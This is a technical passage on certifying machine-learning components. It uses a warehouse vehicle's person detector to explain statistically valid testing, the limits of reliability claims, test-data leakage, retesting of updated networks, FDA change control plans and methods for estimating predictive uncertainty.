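A minimum performance requirement is a measurable threshold that the component must meet. According to *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), both the metrics and their thresholds must come from the risk analysis. In practice, Schweighofer and colleagues start with thresholds from the business case and the law, then refine them based on what could go wrong.

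Dong and colleagues describe one way to do this. A hazard and operability study examines what happens if each of the product's functions acts too late, wrongly or not at all. A fault tree then traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, with a probability for each. A regulator may set the tolerated accident rate at the top of the tree, or the rate may come from the principle that the new system must be at least as safe as the people or conventional machines it replaces.

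The public limit assumed earlier for the warehouse vehicle allows one dangerous failure in 5 million encounters. Suppose a laser scanner can also stop the vehicle, and that it misses one person in 10,000. Leaving brake failures aside, an accident then requires both the scanner and the network to miss the person, with the network reporting low uncertainty. If the two fail independently, the network can miss a person with low uncertainty in one encounter in 500 and still meet the limit, because 500 times 10,000 is 5 million.

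This requirement concerns missed people, so overall accuracy is the wrong metric. In an aisle that is empty 99 percent of the time, a network that always outputs "clear" is 99 percent accurate. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors regularly find metrics that ignore the risk like this.

### Testing against the requirement

Suppose the requirement is 90 percent accuracy and the network labels 94 of 100 test pictures correctly. In this example from Schweighofer and colleagues, the network does not pass, because a worse one could have been lucky. For a network whose true accuracy is exactly 90 percent, the probability of getting at least 94 right is

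P(X ≥ 94) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.117, summed over k from 94 to 100,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures from 100. Statisticians call this probability the p-value and the calculation a binomial test. By convention the tester accepts the claim only if the p-value is at most 0.05. With 188 correct out of 200, the measured accuracy is again 94 percent, but the p-value falls to 0.032 and the network passes. With 187 correct it would have been 0.057, a fail.

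The 5 percent limit protects the public against an inadequate network that passes by chance. The manufacturer bears the risk that an adequate network fails. A network with a true accuracy of 94 percent meets the requirement but would fail the 200-picture test about 42 percent of the time. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a network is inadequate, and a manufacturer who wants a fair chance of passing has to pay for a larger sample.

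For dangerous errors the tester usually hopes to see none at all. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the rate at which this probability has fallen to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. To show that the network misses at most one person in 500, the developers need 1,500 encounters with no confident misses. To allow one miss, they need about 2,400 encounters, and they have to choose between the two before the test.

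The trials must also be independent. An encounter that lasts 10 seconds produces 200 pictures, but it counts as a single trial because errors cluster within an encounter. And the bound applies only to the mix of encounters that the testers sampled, so a separate claim about kneeling workers, for example, needs its own sample. If 1 percent of encounters involve a kneeling worker, 1,500 encounters contain about 15 of them, and detecting all 15 shows only that the network misses fewer than about 18 percent of kneeling workers.

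### One failure in a billion hours

By the same rule, a test would have to run without a failure for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, to support aviation's strictest target of one failure in a billion hours.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA. They took a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testing one unit until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 units, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and they thought testers could rarely afford more than 10 units.

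Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion through Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence changes. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure should give the system a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A thousand clean hours thus justify even odds on the next thousand, and even odds on a billion hours require a billion clean hours first.

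Fixing faults as they appear doesn't close the gap, because frequent faults show up first and each later repair improves reliability less. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure after the 40th failure, and 70 times after the 130th.

They did not consider the target absurd. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, it corresponds to roughly a 10 percent chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Some products have turned out to be extremely reliable after many copies had run for years, but it is difficult to know this before they go on sale.

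*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes an aviation software standard that gives no guidance on predicting failure rates because its writers did not trust the available methods. Certification relies on good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice, however sensible, does not establish a failure rate. Others have cited their argument to defend the standard, saying it is unreasonable to demand proof that is impossible to supply.

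### Ways around the limit

One reply is to design the product so that no single component needs such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines from the British nuclear industry under which a safety assessment could never assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from separate protection. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, add that engineers can calculate a system's reliability only if it has few interacting parts and those parts interact in simple ways.

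The warehouse calculation used this approach. Without the scanner, the network would need 15 million clean encounters, which would take one vehicle 342 years at five an hour. With the scanner, it needs 1,500. But this saving assumes that the scanner is no more likely to miss the people the network misses than anyone else. To confirm this by testing alone, the developers would need 30,000 people whom the network had missed and the scanner had caught. At one network miss in 500 encounters, finding them would again take 15 million encounters.

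Butler and Finelli show how misleading a moderate amount of testing can be as evidence that two programs fail independently. Suppose two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably not reveal it. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Some inputs are hard for all programmers to handle. The case for independence is stronger for a camera and a laser scanner, which work on different physical principles, than for programs written by two teams, but both sensors could miss a worker lying flat under pallet wrap.

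Another reply is to add evidence from before the test, such as the manufacturer's record. If a development method has succeeded in all n past uses, and the observer had no prior opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, so the new product has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining such a record with a clean test helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

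Expert judgement has a similar weakness. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect it to remain part of safety arguments and want to treat the expert's confidence formally. If an expert is 99.9 percent sure that a system fails at most once in a million demands, a cautious assessor has to allow for the 0.1 percent chance that the expert is wrong, in which case the system might fail on every demand. The probability of failure on the next demand could then be as high as about one in 1,000, almost entirely because the expert might be wrong.

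Staged release means accepting a higher risk at first while gathering evidence in use. A hundred warehouse vehicles that each run 4,000 hours a year accumulate 400,000 hours. If none of them has a dangerous failure in the first year, the upper bound is 7.5 failures per million hours, and it reaches the public limit of one per million after seven and a half years without one. In the meantime, the manufacturer could run the vehicles slowly or keep people out of their aisles. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) describes a less strict target early in a product's life as a socio-political decision about acceptable risk. That seems right, since the people in the aisles carry the extra risk and statistics cannot establish whether they consent to it.

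In the same article they acknowledge that cheap computing allows far more simulated testing than in 1993. The doubt then is whether the simulator is realistic and whether the answers are judged correctly. For a camera network, a billion simulated encounters provide little evidence if the simulated people look different from real ones. They also deny that they ever proposed a universal numerical limit. What testing can establish depends on the system and on how much evidence its makers can feasibly gather.

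### Leaked test data

All these calculations assume that the network has never seen the test data. Data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the network or its developers before the test, is probably the most common reason such tests are invalid.

Schweighofer and colleagues describe a well-known case in which researchers trained a network to recognise pneumonia using 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The researchers split the images at random, with 80 percent for training and 20 percent for validation, so many patients had images in both sets. The network could therefore score well by learning features of individual patients. When the researchers later put all of each patient's images in the same set, the measured performance fell.

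The same mistake is easy to make with the warehouse vehicle, because its camera takes a picture every 50 milliseconds. If the developers shuffle all the pictures before splitting them into training and test sets, almost every test picture has a near-duplicate in the training data. They should instead reserve whole sites for the test. Test data can also leak in subtler ways, such as when developers adjust the brightness of all pictures using an average that includes the test set, or use the test errors to improve the network.

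### Why a retrained network needs a new test

Suppose the developers use the log to trace needless stops to the reflective door, and they retrain the network with more pictures taken there. A test result applies only to the exact weights tested, so the old result no longer applies to the network in the vehicle. The retrained network may handle the door better but crouching workers worse, because neural networks can lose what they had learned when they train on new data, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

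Repeating the test after a failure makes it more likely that an inadequate network will be certified. Such a network has up to a 5 percent chance of passing each time. If the developers keep producing inadequate versions and test each one on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 1 − 0.95ⁿ after n attempts, which exceeds one half after 14 attempts. A manufacturer who keeps testing until a version passes can therefore eventually get a certificate, even if every version is inadequate.

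The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of planned tests, so ten tests get 0.5 percent each. It is safe but strict, and the manufacturer has to know in advance how many updates there will be.

Schweighofer and colleagues propose two methods that suit a series of updates better. In fixed-sequence testing, developers test the versions in order, each at the full 5 percent significance level, and stop permanently at the first failure. The chance of approving any inadequate version is at most 5 percent, because this can happen only if the earliest inadequate version passes its test. The severe drawback is that after one unlucky test, no later version can be approved.

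The statistician Brian Wiens devised a sequential procedure that allows the series to continue. The manufacturer divides the 5 percent among the planned versions in advance. It then tests each version at that version's own share, plus the whole significance level of the previous version if that one passed. If the previous version failed, its level is lost. The table applies this to five versions with a share of 1 percent each, a required accuracy of 90 percent and invented results on 200 new pictures per version.

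| Version | Significance level | Correct out of 200 | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 190 | 0.008 | Pass |
| 2 | 2% | 189 | 0.017 | Pass |
| 3 | 3% | 187 | 0.057 | Fail |
| 4 | 1% | 190 | 0.008 | Pass |
| 5 | 2% | 188 | 0.032 | Fail |

Under fixed-sequence testing, the failure of version 3 would have ended the series. Under this procedure, version 4 can still pass. The drawback is that version 5 fails with a result that would have passed a single test. Schweighofer and colleagues cite a proof that the procedure keeps the chance of ever approving an inadequate version at or below 5 percent, whichever versions are inadequate.

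Both methods deal only with luck and don't help if the developers tune each version on the test pictures. A manufacturer therefore needs new test data for every update or an independent body that keeps the data sealed. The shares must also add up to 5 percent over the product's whole life, so they have to keep shrinking if the series of updates is open-ended, and the next version after a late failure may face a very strict test.

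### Updates that a regulator approves in advance

The FDA's route for planned updates to medical devices is called a predetermined change control plan, and American law has explicitly provided for it since December 2022. Healthcare Dive reported that the agency had authorised such plans in all three of its main approval pathways.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts of a plan, and the August 2025 version keeps the same structure. The description of modifications lists a small number of specific changes. The modification protocol sets out the data, retraining method, tests and acceptance criteria for each change, and the impact assessment covers the benefits and risks. A plan for the brain haemorrhage detector might allow retraining on images from a new make of scanner, provided that the device still finds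 significantly more than 90 percent of haemorrhages in an independent test. The FDA says test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, which guards against the kind of leakage in the pneumonia study.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The agency will also consider automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals, although a device that adapts separately at 50 hospitals becomes 50 different models that all need evidence.

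If a new version misses its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A manufacturer who departs from the plan would generally be selling an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, which the FDA can have seized.

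Fixing the criteria in advance stops a manufacturer from lowering the threshold after seeing the result. It does not by itself limit the number of attempts, so a reviewer should also ask for the modification protocol to include the order of the tests and the significance level of each.

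## What predictive uncertainty measures

The tests in the previous section measure how often the network errs over a whole domain. But the vehicle has to decide whether to brake based on the image it has just taken, so it needs an estimate of the uncertainty in that particular prediction. This predictive uncertainty describes how likely a single prediction is to be wrong, or how far off it is likely to be.

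In classification, the estimate comes from the probabilities that the network assigns to the labels. With 0.93 for "clear" and 0.07 for "person ahead", the simplest measure is the probability left over for the other label, 0.07. A common alternative is Shannon entropy,

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

which measures how evenly the probability spreads over the labels. With two labels it runs from 0 bits, when one label has all the probability, to 1 bit when each has half. For 0.93 and 0.07 it is 0.37 bits.

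In regression, the usual measure is the spread of the predicted distribution. A network that estimates the distance to a person might output 4 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If its errors follow a normal distribution with that spread, the true distance lies within 1 metre of the estimate about 95 percent of the time.

### Numbers that look similar

If the estimates for single predictions are right, their mean over the domain equals the average error rate. But the mean can also equal the average error rate when the single estimates are wrong, as with the vehicle whose estimated chance of error was 3 percent in both bright light and near darkness.

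A network's raw confidence score may not be the probability that its answer is right. The last layer of a classifier gives each label a score, which can be any number. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the outputs are positive and add up to 1. Scores of 2.6 for "clear" and 0 for "person ahead" become 0.93 and 0.07. If the developers doubled every score, each image would keep its label and the accuracy would not change, but the 0.93 would become 0.995. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, warn that such outputs may not indicate the actual probability of a correct answer. Developers need separate evidence that the outputs match this probability, which is the purpose of calibration.

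Measurement uncertainty, an older notion from metrology (the science of measurement), describes the spread of values that one can reasonably attribute to a measured quantity, such as 3 centimetres either way for a laser scanner's distance reading. The classifier's output is a label such as "person", not a measured quantity. Even when a network estimates distance, the camera's measurement uncertainty covers only errors in the pixels, and the network adds errors of its own. A camera data sheet is therefore poor evidence of how uncertain the predictions are.

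Burton and Herd use a separate term, assurance uncertainty, for a lack of confidence that the argument for the product's safety is complete and valid. They grade it on a four-level scale from the economist Sheila Dow, and numbers become less useful at each higher level. The first level covers randomness in the world. The second covers the statistical confidence of a measurement, which the 1,500 clean encounters from the earlier calculation address. The third concerns the evidence itself, such as whether those encounters represent the customers' sites. The fourth concerns knowledge of how the whole situation works, including whether anyone has thought of workers under pallet wrap.

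The vehicle cannot brake in response to this kind of doubt, because no onboard signal represents it. The network may output a 1 percent chance of error for every image even when the certifier has good reason to distrust the test behind that figure. In a 2023 seminar on the article, Burton recommended compensating for the gap between estimated and actual risk by using conservative assurance methods or adding protection elsewhere in the system.

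### Splitting the total

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, and more training data would not remove it. Suppose a rack hides everything in an image except a sleeve. Many more such images may only confirm that half the sleeves belong to a worker and half to a jacket on a hook. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about the right model, and more data could reduce it. A network whose training data included only three kneeling workers has high epistemic uncertainty when it processes an image of a fourth.

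A single network cannot separate the two. It captures aleatoric uncertainty about the label but "pretends full certainty" about the probabilities themselves, as Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) put it in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*. Developers therefore compare several models that all fit the training data. According to Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, cost usually limits such an ensemble to between five and ten networks. If M models give the probabilities p₁ to p_M for one picture, and p̄ is their average, then

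H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the average entropy of the individual models, represents the aleatoric part. The remainder, the mutual information I, represents the epistemic part and measures how far the models' probabilities diverge, on average, from p̄. Schweighofer and colleagues present this formula as the most common definition, so certifiers are likely to see it in manufacturers' files.

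If two pairs of models each give "person ahead" an average probability of 50 percent, the total predictive uncertainty is 1 bit for each pair.

| Outputs for "person ahead" | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 99% and 1% | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

In the first pair, each model has an entropy of 1 bit and the two agree completely. In the second, each model has an entropy of 0.08 bits, because 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 0.08. The other 0.92 bits of entropy in the averaged prediction come from their disagreement. A product that receives only the average cannot distinguish the two cases.

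For regression, a similar formula uses variances. The mean of the models' variances represents the aleatoric part, and the variance of their means represents the epistemic part (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*). If two networks estimate 3 and 5 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the aleatoric part is 0.25 square metres and the epistemic part is 1 square metre. The total is 1.25 square metres, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1 metres.

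### Why a certifier cares which kind it is

The two kinds of uncertainty call for different remedies. De Jong and colleagues compare a picture of a clearly visible but unfamiliar object, which a person or a better model might recognise, with a picture in which the object is hidden. Asking a person about the second picture would not help, so the sensible response is to take a new one.

The warehouse vehicle has 50 milliseconds, and a person in its path may be a few metres away, so it should brake whichever kind of uncertainty is high. The distinction matters most afterwards, when someone has to decide what to do about the 31 stops beside the reflective door. If the uncertainty there is epistemic, the developers can collect more pictures of the door, or the manufacturer can exclude such doors from the certified domain. If it is aleatoric, because glare wipes out the part of the picture that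 matters, more pictures of the same sort will not help. The vehicle then needs another sensor, or its operator has to accept the stops. A manufacturer who promises to fix the problem with more data is claiming that the uncertainty is epistemic, and the certifier can ask for evidence.

### Does the split hold up?

That evidence is harder to supply than the formula suggests, partly because uncertainty that more data would not remove might still be reduced by changing the sensor or the network. A thermal camera could distinguish the worker's sleeve from the jacket, and a larger network might detect a fold in the cloth that a smaller one misses. Wimmer and colleagues found that an ensemble's aleatoric estimate fell considerably when they gave each of its networks more capacity.

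The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the estimation method. In one experiment, classifiers trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones were tested on near-squares, which are ambiguous by construction. An ensemble of separately trained networks behaved roughly as expected and gave a higher aleatoric estimate. A different method, which varies the weights around a single trained network, attributed most of the uncertainty to the epistemic part. The choice of method would therefore determine whether a manufacturer bought a better sensor or collected more training images.

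Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, reply that uncertainty can be split rigorously into reducible and irreducible parts once three things are fixed: how serious each kind of error is, the learning method, and how the developers will gather new data. The reducible part is today's uncertainty minus what the developers should expect to remain after unlimited new data. If they take new pictures only in bright aisles, their uncertainty about the loading bay may never shrink, so it counts as irreducible under that plan. This definition suits certification because a manufacturer can write down all three choices. Since nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest estimating how much a realistic amount would reduce the uncertainty.

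Wimmer and colleagues also object to mutual information itself. A learner that knows nothing about the probability of a person ahead considers every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Its uncertainty should be almost entirely epistemic, yet the formula gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.28 of epistemic. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit only for a learner that is sure the probability is exactly 0 or exactly 1 and considers those two equally likely. That learner knows much more than the first, because it has ruled out every value in between. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses better than it measures ignorance.

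Their argument against adding aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to get the total is simpler. Before any training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum, which is 1 bit on this scale. If the total is the sum of the two parts, aleatoric uncertainty must then be zero, even for a picture whose two possible labels are equally likely. Total minus epistemic uncertainty is therefore at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

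Bickford Smith and colleagues agree that mutual information can be a very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. In their simple test models, it was closer to how much the next labelled example would reduce the model's uncertainty about its parameters. It also worked better than total entropy for choosing which examples to label. So it can be a good guide to which warehouse pictures to collect next, even though it is a bad measure of how much uncertainty comes from the network's limited training data.

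### Two estimates that move together

In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022) reported that the two kinds of uncertainty interact as a network learns, although they should not. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) then examined the problem on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For all twelve methods to which they applied the entropy formula, the rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 (1 would mean that both ranked the photographs identically), so the second estimate adds little to a diagnosis.

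Some of this correlation is genuine, because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet, which gives networks less chance to learn from them. Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45. They calculated this by comparing disagreement among human labellers with the models' epistemic estimates, so the figure depends partly on the estimates being evaluated.

De Jong and colleagues argue that correlation between estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is the wrong test of whether the estimates separate the two, because good estimates must correlate if the two kinds of uncertainty occur together. They propose changing one kind while holding the other fixed. They trained networks on between 1 and 100 percent of the data to change epistemic uncertainty, and randomly swapped a growing share of the labels to change aleatoric uncertainty. Each estimate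 should rise as accuracy falls in its own experiment and not change with accuracy in the other.

With an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate passed because its correlation with the effect of swapped labels was only 0.015, but the aleatoric estimate failed because its correlation with the effect of changing the amount of data was 0.947. This partly restores the case for the epistemic estimate, but only under favourable conditions. When de Jong and colleagues started from networks already trained on other photographs, a common way to save data, the two estimates became almost impossible to tell apart. Their test also concerns averages over a dataset, and they warn that success there does not guarantee a correct split for an individual picture. A certifier should be wary of any product that uses that split to choose between two safety responses.

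### Models that agree and are wrong

A low epistemic estimate can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose engineers use a straight line to predict a vehicle's stopping distance from its speed. At a steady deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the true distance grows with the square of the speed and reaches 1 metre at the vehicle's top speed of 2 metres per second. A line fitted to plentiful data, spread evenly between standstill and top speed, predicts 0.83 metres there. Lines fitted to different datasets of this kind would be almost identical, so the variance between models would be close to zero despite the 17-centimetre error.

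Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that bias, or systematic error, belongs to epistemic uncertainty as much as variance does, and that existing methods leave it out. They show that even when a model is flexible enough in principle to represent the truth, regularisation, the usual means of keeping a network from fitting noise, can introduce bias that distorts the uncertainty estimates.

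*Can we trust our models?* (2026) concedes part of this by proving that the spread of a model's predictions cannot encode bias if the model is "epistemically calibrated", but argues that such a model can still be trusted locally. The two papers define bias differently. Jiménez and colleagues compare a prediction with the true probability for that particular input, while the reply averages over all inputs that receive the same prediction. Both can be right, but the average gives little assurance about the prediction for a worker under pallet wrap if thousands of images of empty aisles receive the same prediction.

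Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, write that ensembles measure "disagreement among existing hypotheses, not ignorance about missing ones". If five networks all output 99 percent "clear" for that worker, the total uncertainty is 0.08 bits and the epistemic part is zero. They want developers to estimate a third quantity, domain uncertainty, which reflects how plausible the input is given the training data. Using it improved the choice of which predictions to reject in their experiment, but they used the true plausibility, which developers of a real product cannot know. They accept that estimating it for images is very hard.

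The evidence conflicts on whether epistemic estimates can at least flag unfamiliar inputs. Hofman and colleagues found that mutual information did this best among the measures they compared. Aldomà and colleagues mixed familiar photographs with pictures of house numbers and found that rejecting by epistemic uncertainty gave the worst results. The tests may explain part of the difference, because Aldomà and colleagues scored the accuracy of the remaining predictions, which also improves when a measure rejects familiar but ambiguous pictures. Either way, a certifier cannot assume that every input from outside the certified domain will produce a high epistemic estimate.

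### What a requirement can demand

A requirement that the component "shall quantify epistemic uncertainty" is ambiguous, because researchers use the term for several different quantities. Bickford Smith and colleagues assign a penalty to each possible mistake and define uncertainty as the penalty that a decision-maker should expect even after choosing the best available action. This definition gives the variance when the task is to estimate a distance and the penalty is the squared error. It gives entropy when the task is to state probabilities and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label.

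Neither loss describes the decision to brake. An image with a 2 percent chance of a person ahead and one with a 98 percent chance have the same entropy, 0.14 bits. If the vehicle acts on the more likely label, it risks hitting someone in the first case and stopping needlessly in the second. Hofman and colleagues reach the same conclusion for rejection in general: the uncertainty measure should match the loss the product is meant to avoid, and no measure is best for every task.

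The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, already contains much of what a certifier needs. Developers must specify whether the uncertainty estimate is a category, such as "certain" or "uncertain", or a probability of failure. If they use the estimate to intercept errors, their risk analysis should also cover the responses to a high value. If they omit the estimate, they must justify that in detail.

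For the warehouse vehicle, one requirement could read: "For each picture, the component outputs the probability that a person is in the vehicle's path within 5 metres, and the vehicle brakes when this exceeds a threshold derived from the tolerated rate of harm." A second could cover maintenance: "Each month, the developers rank the logged stops by the mutual information between five networks and label the highest-ranked pictures first." The developers have to calculate the mutual information offline, because the vehicle has time for only four runs per picture. A poor ranking wastes some labelling effort, but if the probability of a person in the path is too low, the vehicle may hit someone, so the manufacturer has to test that probability against pictures whose correct answers are known.

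## Choosing an uncertainty method for the data and the product

Before the developers can test the vehicle's probabilities, they need a method that produces them. Dozens exist, and they differ most obviously in how much computation they need. Some run the network once per picture and others run it five or ten times, while one searches for new versions of the network for each picture. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend uncertainty estimates for inputs that are hard to predict and for those at the edge of the application domain, which rarely occur in training. A method that works well on ordinary pictures may do badly on these inputs.

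### Several networks or several passes

A deep ensemble is a group of networks, usually five, that developers train separately on the same data from different random starting weights. The product runs all of them on each picture and averages their probabilities. If three networks output 1, 2 and 60 percent for "person ahead", the average is 21 percent, a much stronger reason to brake than the first network's 1 percent. The method assumes the networks will disagree where they had too little training data.

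In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard. An ensemble of five networks needs five times as much training, memory and computing as a single network, and adding more networks improves the results little. Gillis and Trappenberg also cite evidence that the advantage of ensembles narrows once developers calibrate the individual networks properly.

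Dropout sampling gets several answers from one network. During training, dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, which keeps the units from depending too much on each other. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but in dropout sampling they leave it on, run the same picture several times and use the average and spread of the answers. The method needs no extra training, but running ten passes takes as long as running ten networks. All the passes use parts of the same set of weights, so the answers tend to be similar, and the method usually underestimates epistemic uncertainty far from the training data. Adjusting the dropout rate to improve accuracy also changes the size of the uncertainty estimates.

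Some ensembles use fewer resources by sharing computation or weights between their members. A packed ensemble runs several small networks side by side inside one larger network. In BatchEnsemble, each member multiplies a common set of weights by a few numbers of its own. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 finding that BatchEnsemble's members behave almost identically, so they act like a single network. An auditor whose safety file mentions an ensemble should therefore ask how much its members share.

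### A single pass

The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network with weights w*. The developers measure how sharply the training loss curves upward as the weights move away from w*. This curvature is a matrix H, and the method treats the plausible weights as a normal distribution with mean w* and covariance H⁻¹. With a single weight, a curvature of 4 would give a variance of 0.25, and a curvature of 0.01 would give a variance of 100. For a network with 10 million weights, H has 100 trillion entries, so developers usually apply the method only to the last layer.

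The uncertain weights give the network's score a variance σ². For two labels, a common approximation divides the score by √(1 + πσ²/8) before converting it to a probability. A score of 2.6 in favour of "clear" normally becomes a probability of 93 percent. If the variance is 16, the approximation reduces the score to 0.96 and the probability to 72 percent.

Last-layer Laplace needs no retraining and very little time per image. But the last layer receives only the features the earlier layers compute. If those layers give a worker under pallet wrap the same features as an empty aisle, the variance stays low. Gillis and Trappenberg rate the method as no better or only slightly better than an ordinary softmax output at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

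An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence for each label. Developers usually add 1 to each amount, and the probability of a label is its share of the new total. Evidence of 12 for "clear" and 0 for "person ahead" gives "clear" a probability of 13/14, or 93 percent. Evidence of 129 and 9 gives 130/140, which is also 93 percent, but the total is ten times as large. The uncertainty is the number of labels divided by the total, or 0.14 in the first case and 0.014 in the second. But the training data contain no correct values for the amount of evidence. Its scale depends heavily on a penalty term that the developers choose, and the basic version of the network is often overconfident on inputs far from the training data. One remedy is to train on examples of unfamiliar inputs, which helps only if they resemble the inputs the product will later receive.

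Gaussian processes base their uncertainty directly on distance from the training data. The developers choose a function k that measures how similar two inputs are, and the prediction for a new input depends mostly on the training examples most similar to it. With a single noise-free training example and k = exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the inputs, the variance at a new input is 1 − exp(−d²). It is 0 at the example, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and almost 1 at a distance of 3. With n examples, the standard calculation inverts an n-by-n matrix, which takes time proportional to n³. A million pictures would need a matrix with a trillion entries. Distance between raw pixels is also a poor measure of similarity, since shifting a picture slightly to the left changes most of its pixels.

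Distance-aware networks combine the two ideas. A neural network computes features under a constraint that roughly keeps dissimilar inputs apart, and an approximate Gaussian process serves as the last layer. Gillis and Trappenberg write that one such network, SNGP, matches a deep ensemble with little more computation than a single pass, although it scores slightly lower in their own table. Related methods measure how densely the training data fill the feature space around the new input. Developers have to build the constraint in before training, and the quality of the estimates is sensitive to the architecture and training settings.

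### Estimating a distance

If the network estimates the distance to a person, it can output a mean μ and a variance σ² in one pass. For a true distance y, the training loss, apart from a constant, is

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

If the estimate is wrong by 1 metre, the loss is 1.31 for a predicted standard deviation of 0.5 metres, 0.5 for 1 metre and 1.15 for 3 metres. The loss is lowest when the predicted standard deviation matches the actual error. This method, mean-variance regression, assumes normally distributed errors and measures only aleatoric uncertainty. A known problem is that an error's effect on μ during training is proportional to 1/σ², so the same 1-metre error has 36 times less effect at a standard deviation of 3 metres than at 0.5. Training can therefore do little to improve the cases the network fits worst, although there are corrected versions of the loss.

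Quantile regression makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. The developers train the model to predict a distance that the true value falls below only 5 percent of the time, by penalizing each metre of overestimation 19 times as heavily as a metre of underestimation. This suits a product that needs a cautious lower limit more than a best guess. Like mean-variance regression, quantile regression does not indicate when an input is unfamiliar. Conformal prediction can add a coverage guarantee to the resulting intervals.

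### Searching for a rival model

An ensemble finds disagreement only if its members happen to disagree. QUAM, short for "quantification of uncertainty with adversarial models", searches for it. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, look for a second set of weights that explains the training data about as well as the deployed network but gives a different answer for the new input. (Kajetan Schweighofer is also a first author of the TÜV AUSTRIA paper.) For a deployed network w, a rival w̃ must satisfy two conditions:

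|log p(w | data) − log p(w̃ | data)| ≤ γ and D(w, w̃) ≥ Λ.

The first limits how much better or worse the rival model can fit the data, and the second sets a minimum difference D between the two models' answers. The search starts at w and changes the weights step by step to push the answer towards one label. A penalty applies when the training loss rises too far, and it grows from round to round. The standard version repeats the search for every label and weights all the models it passes through by how well they fit the data.

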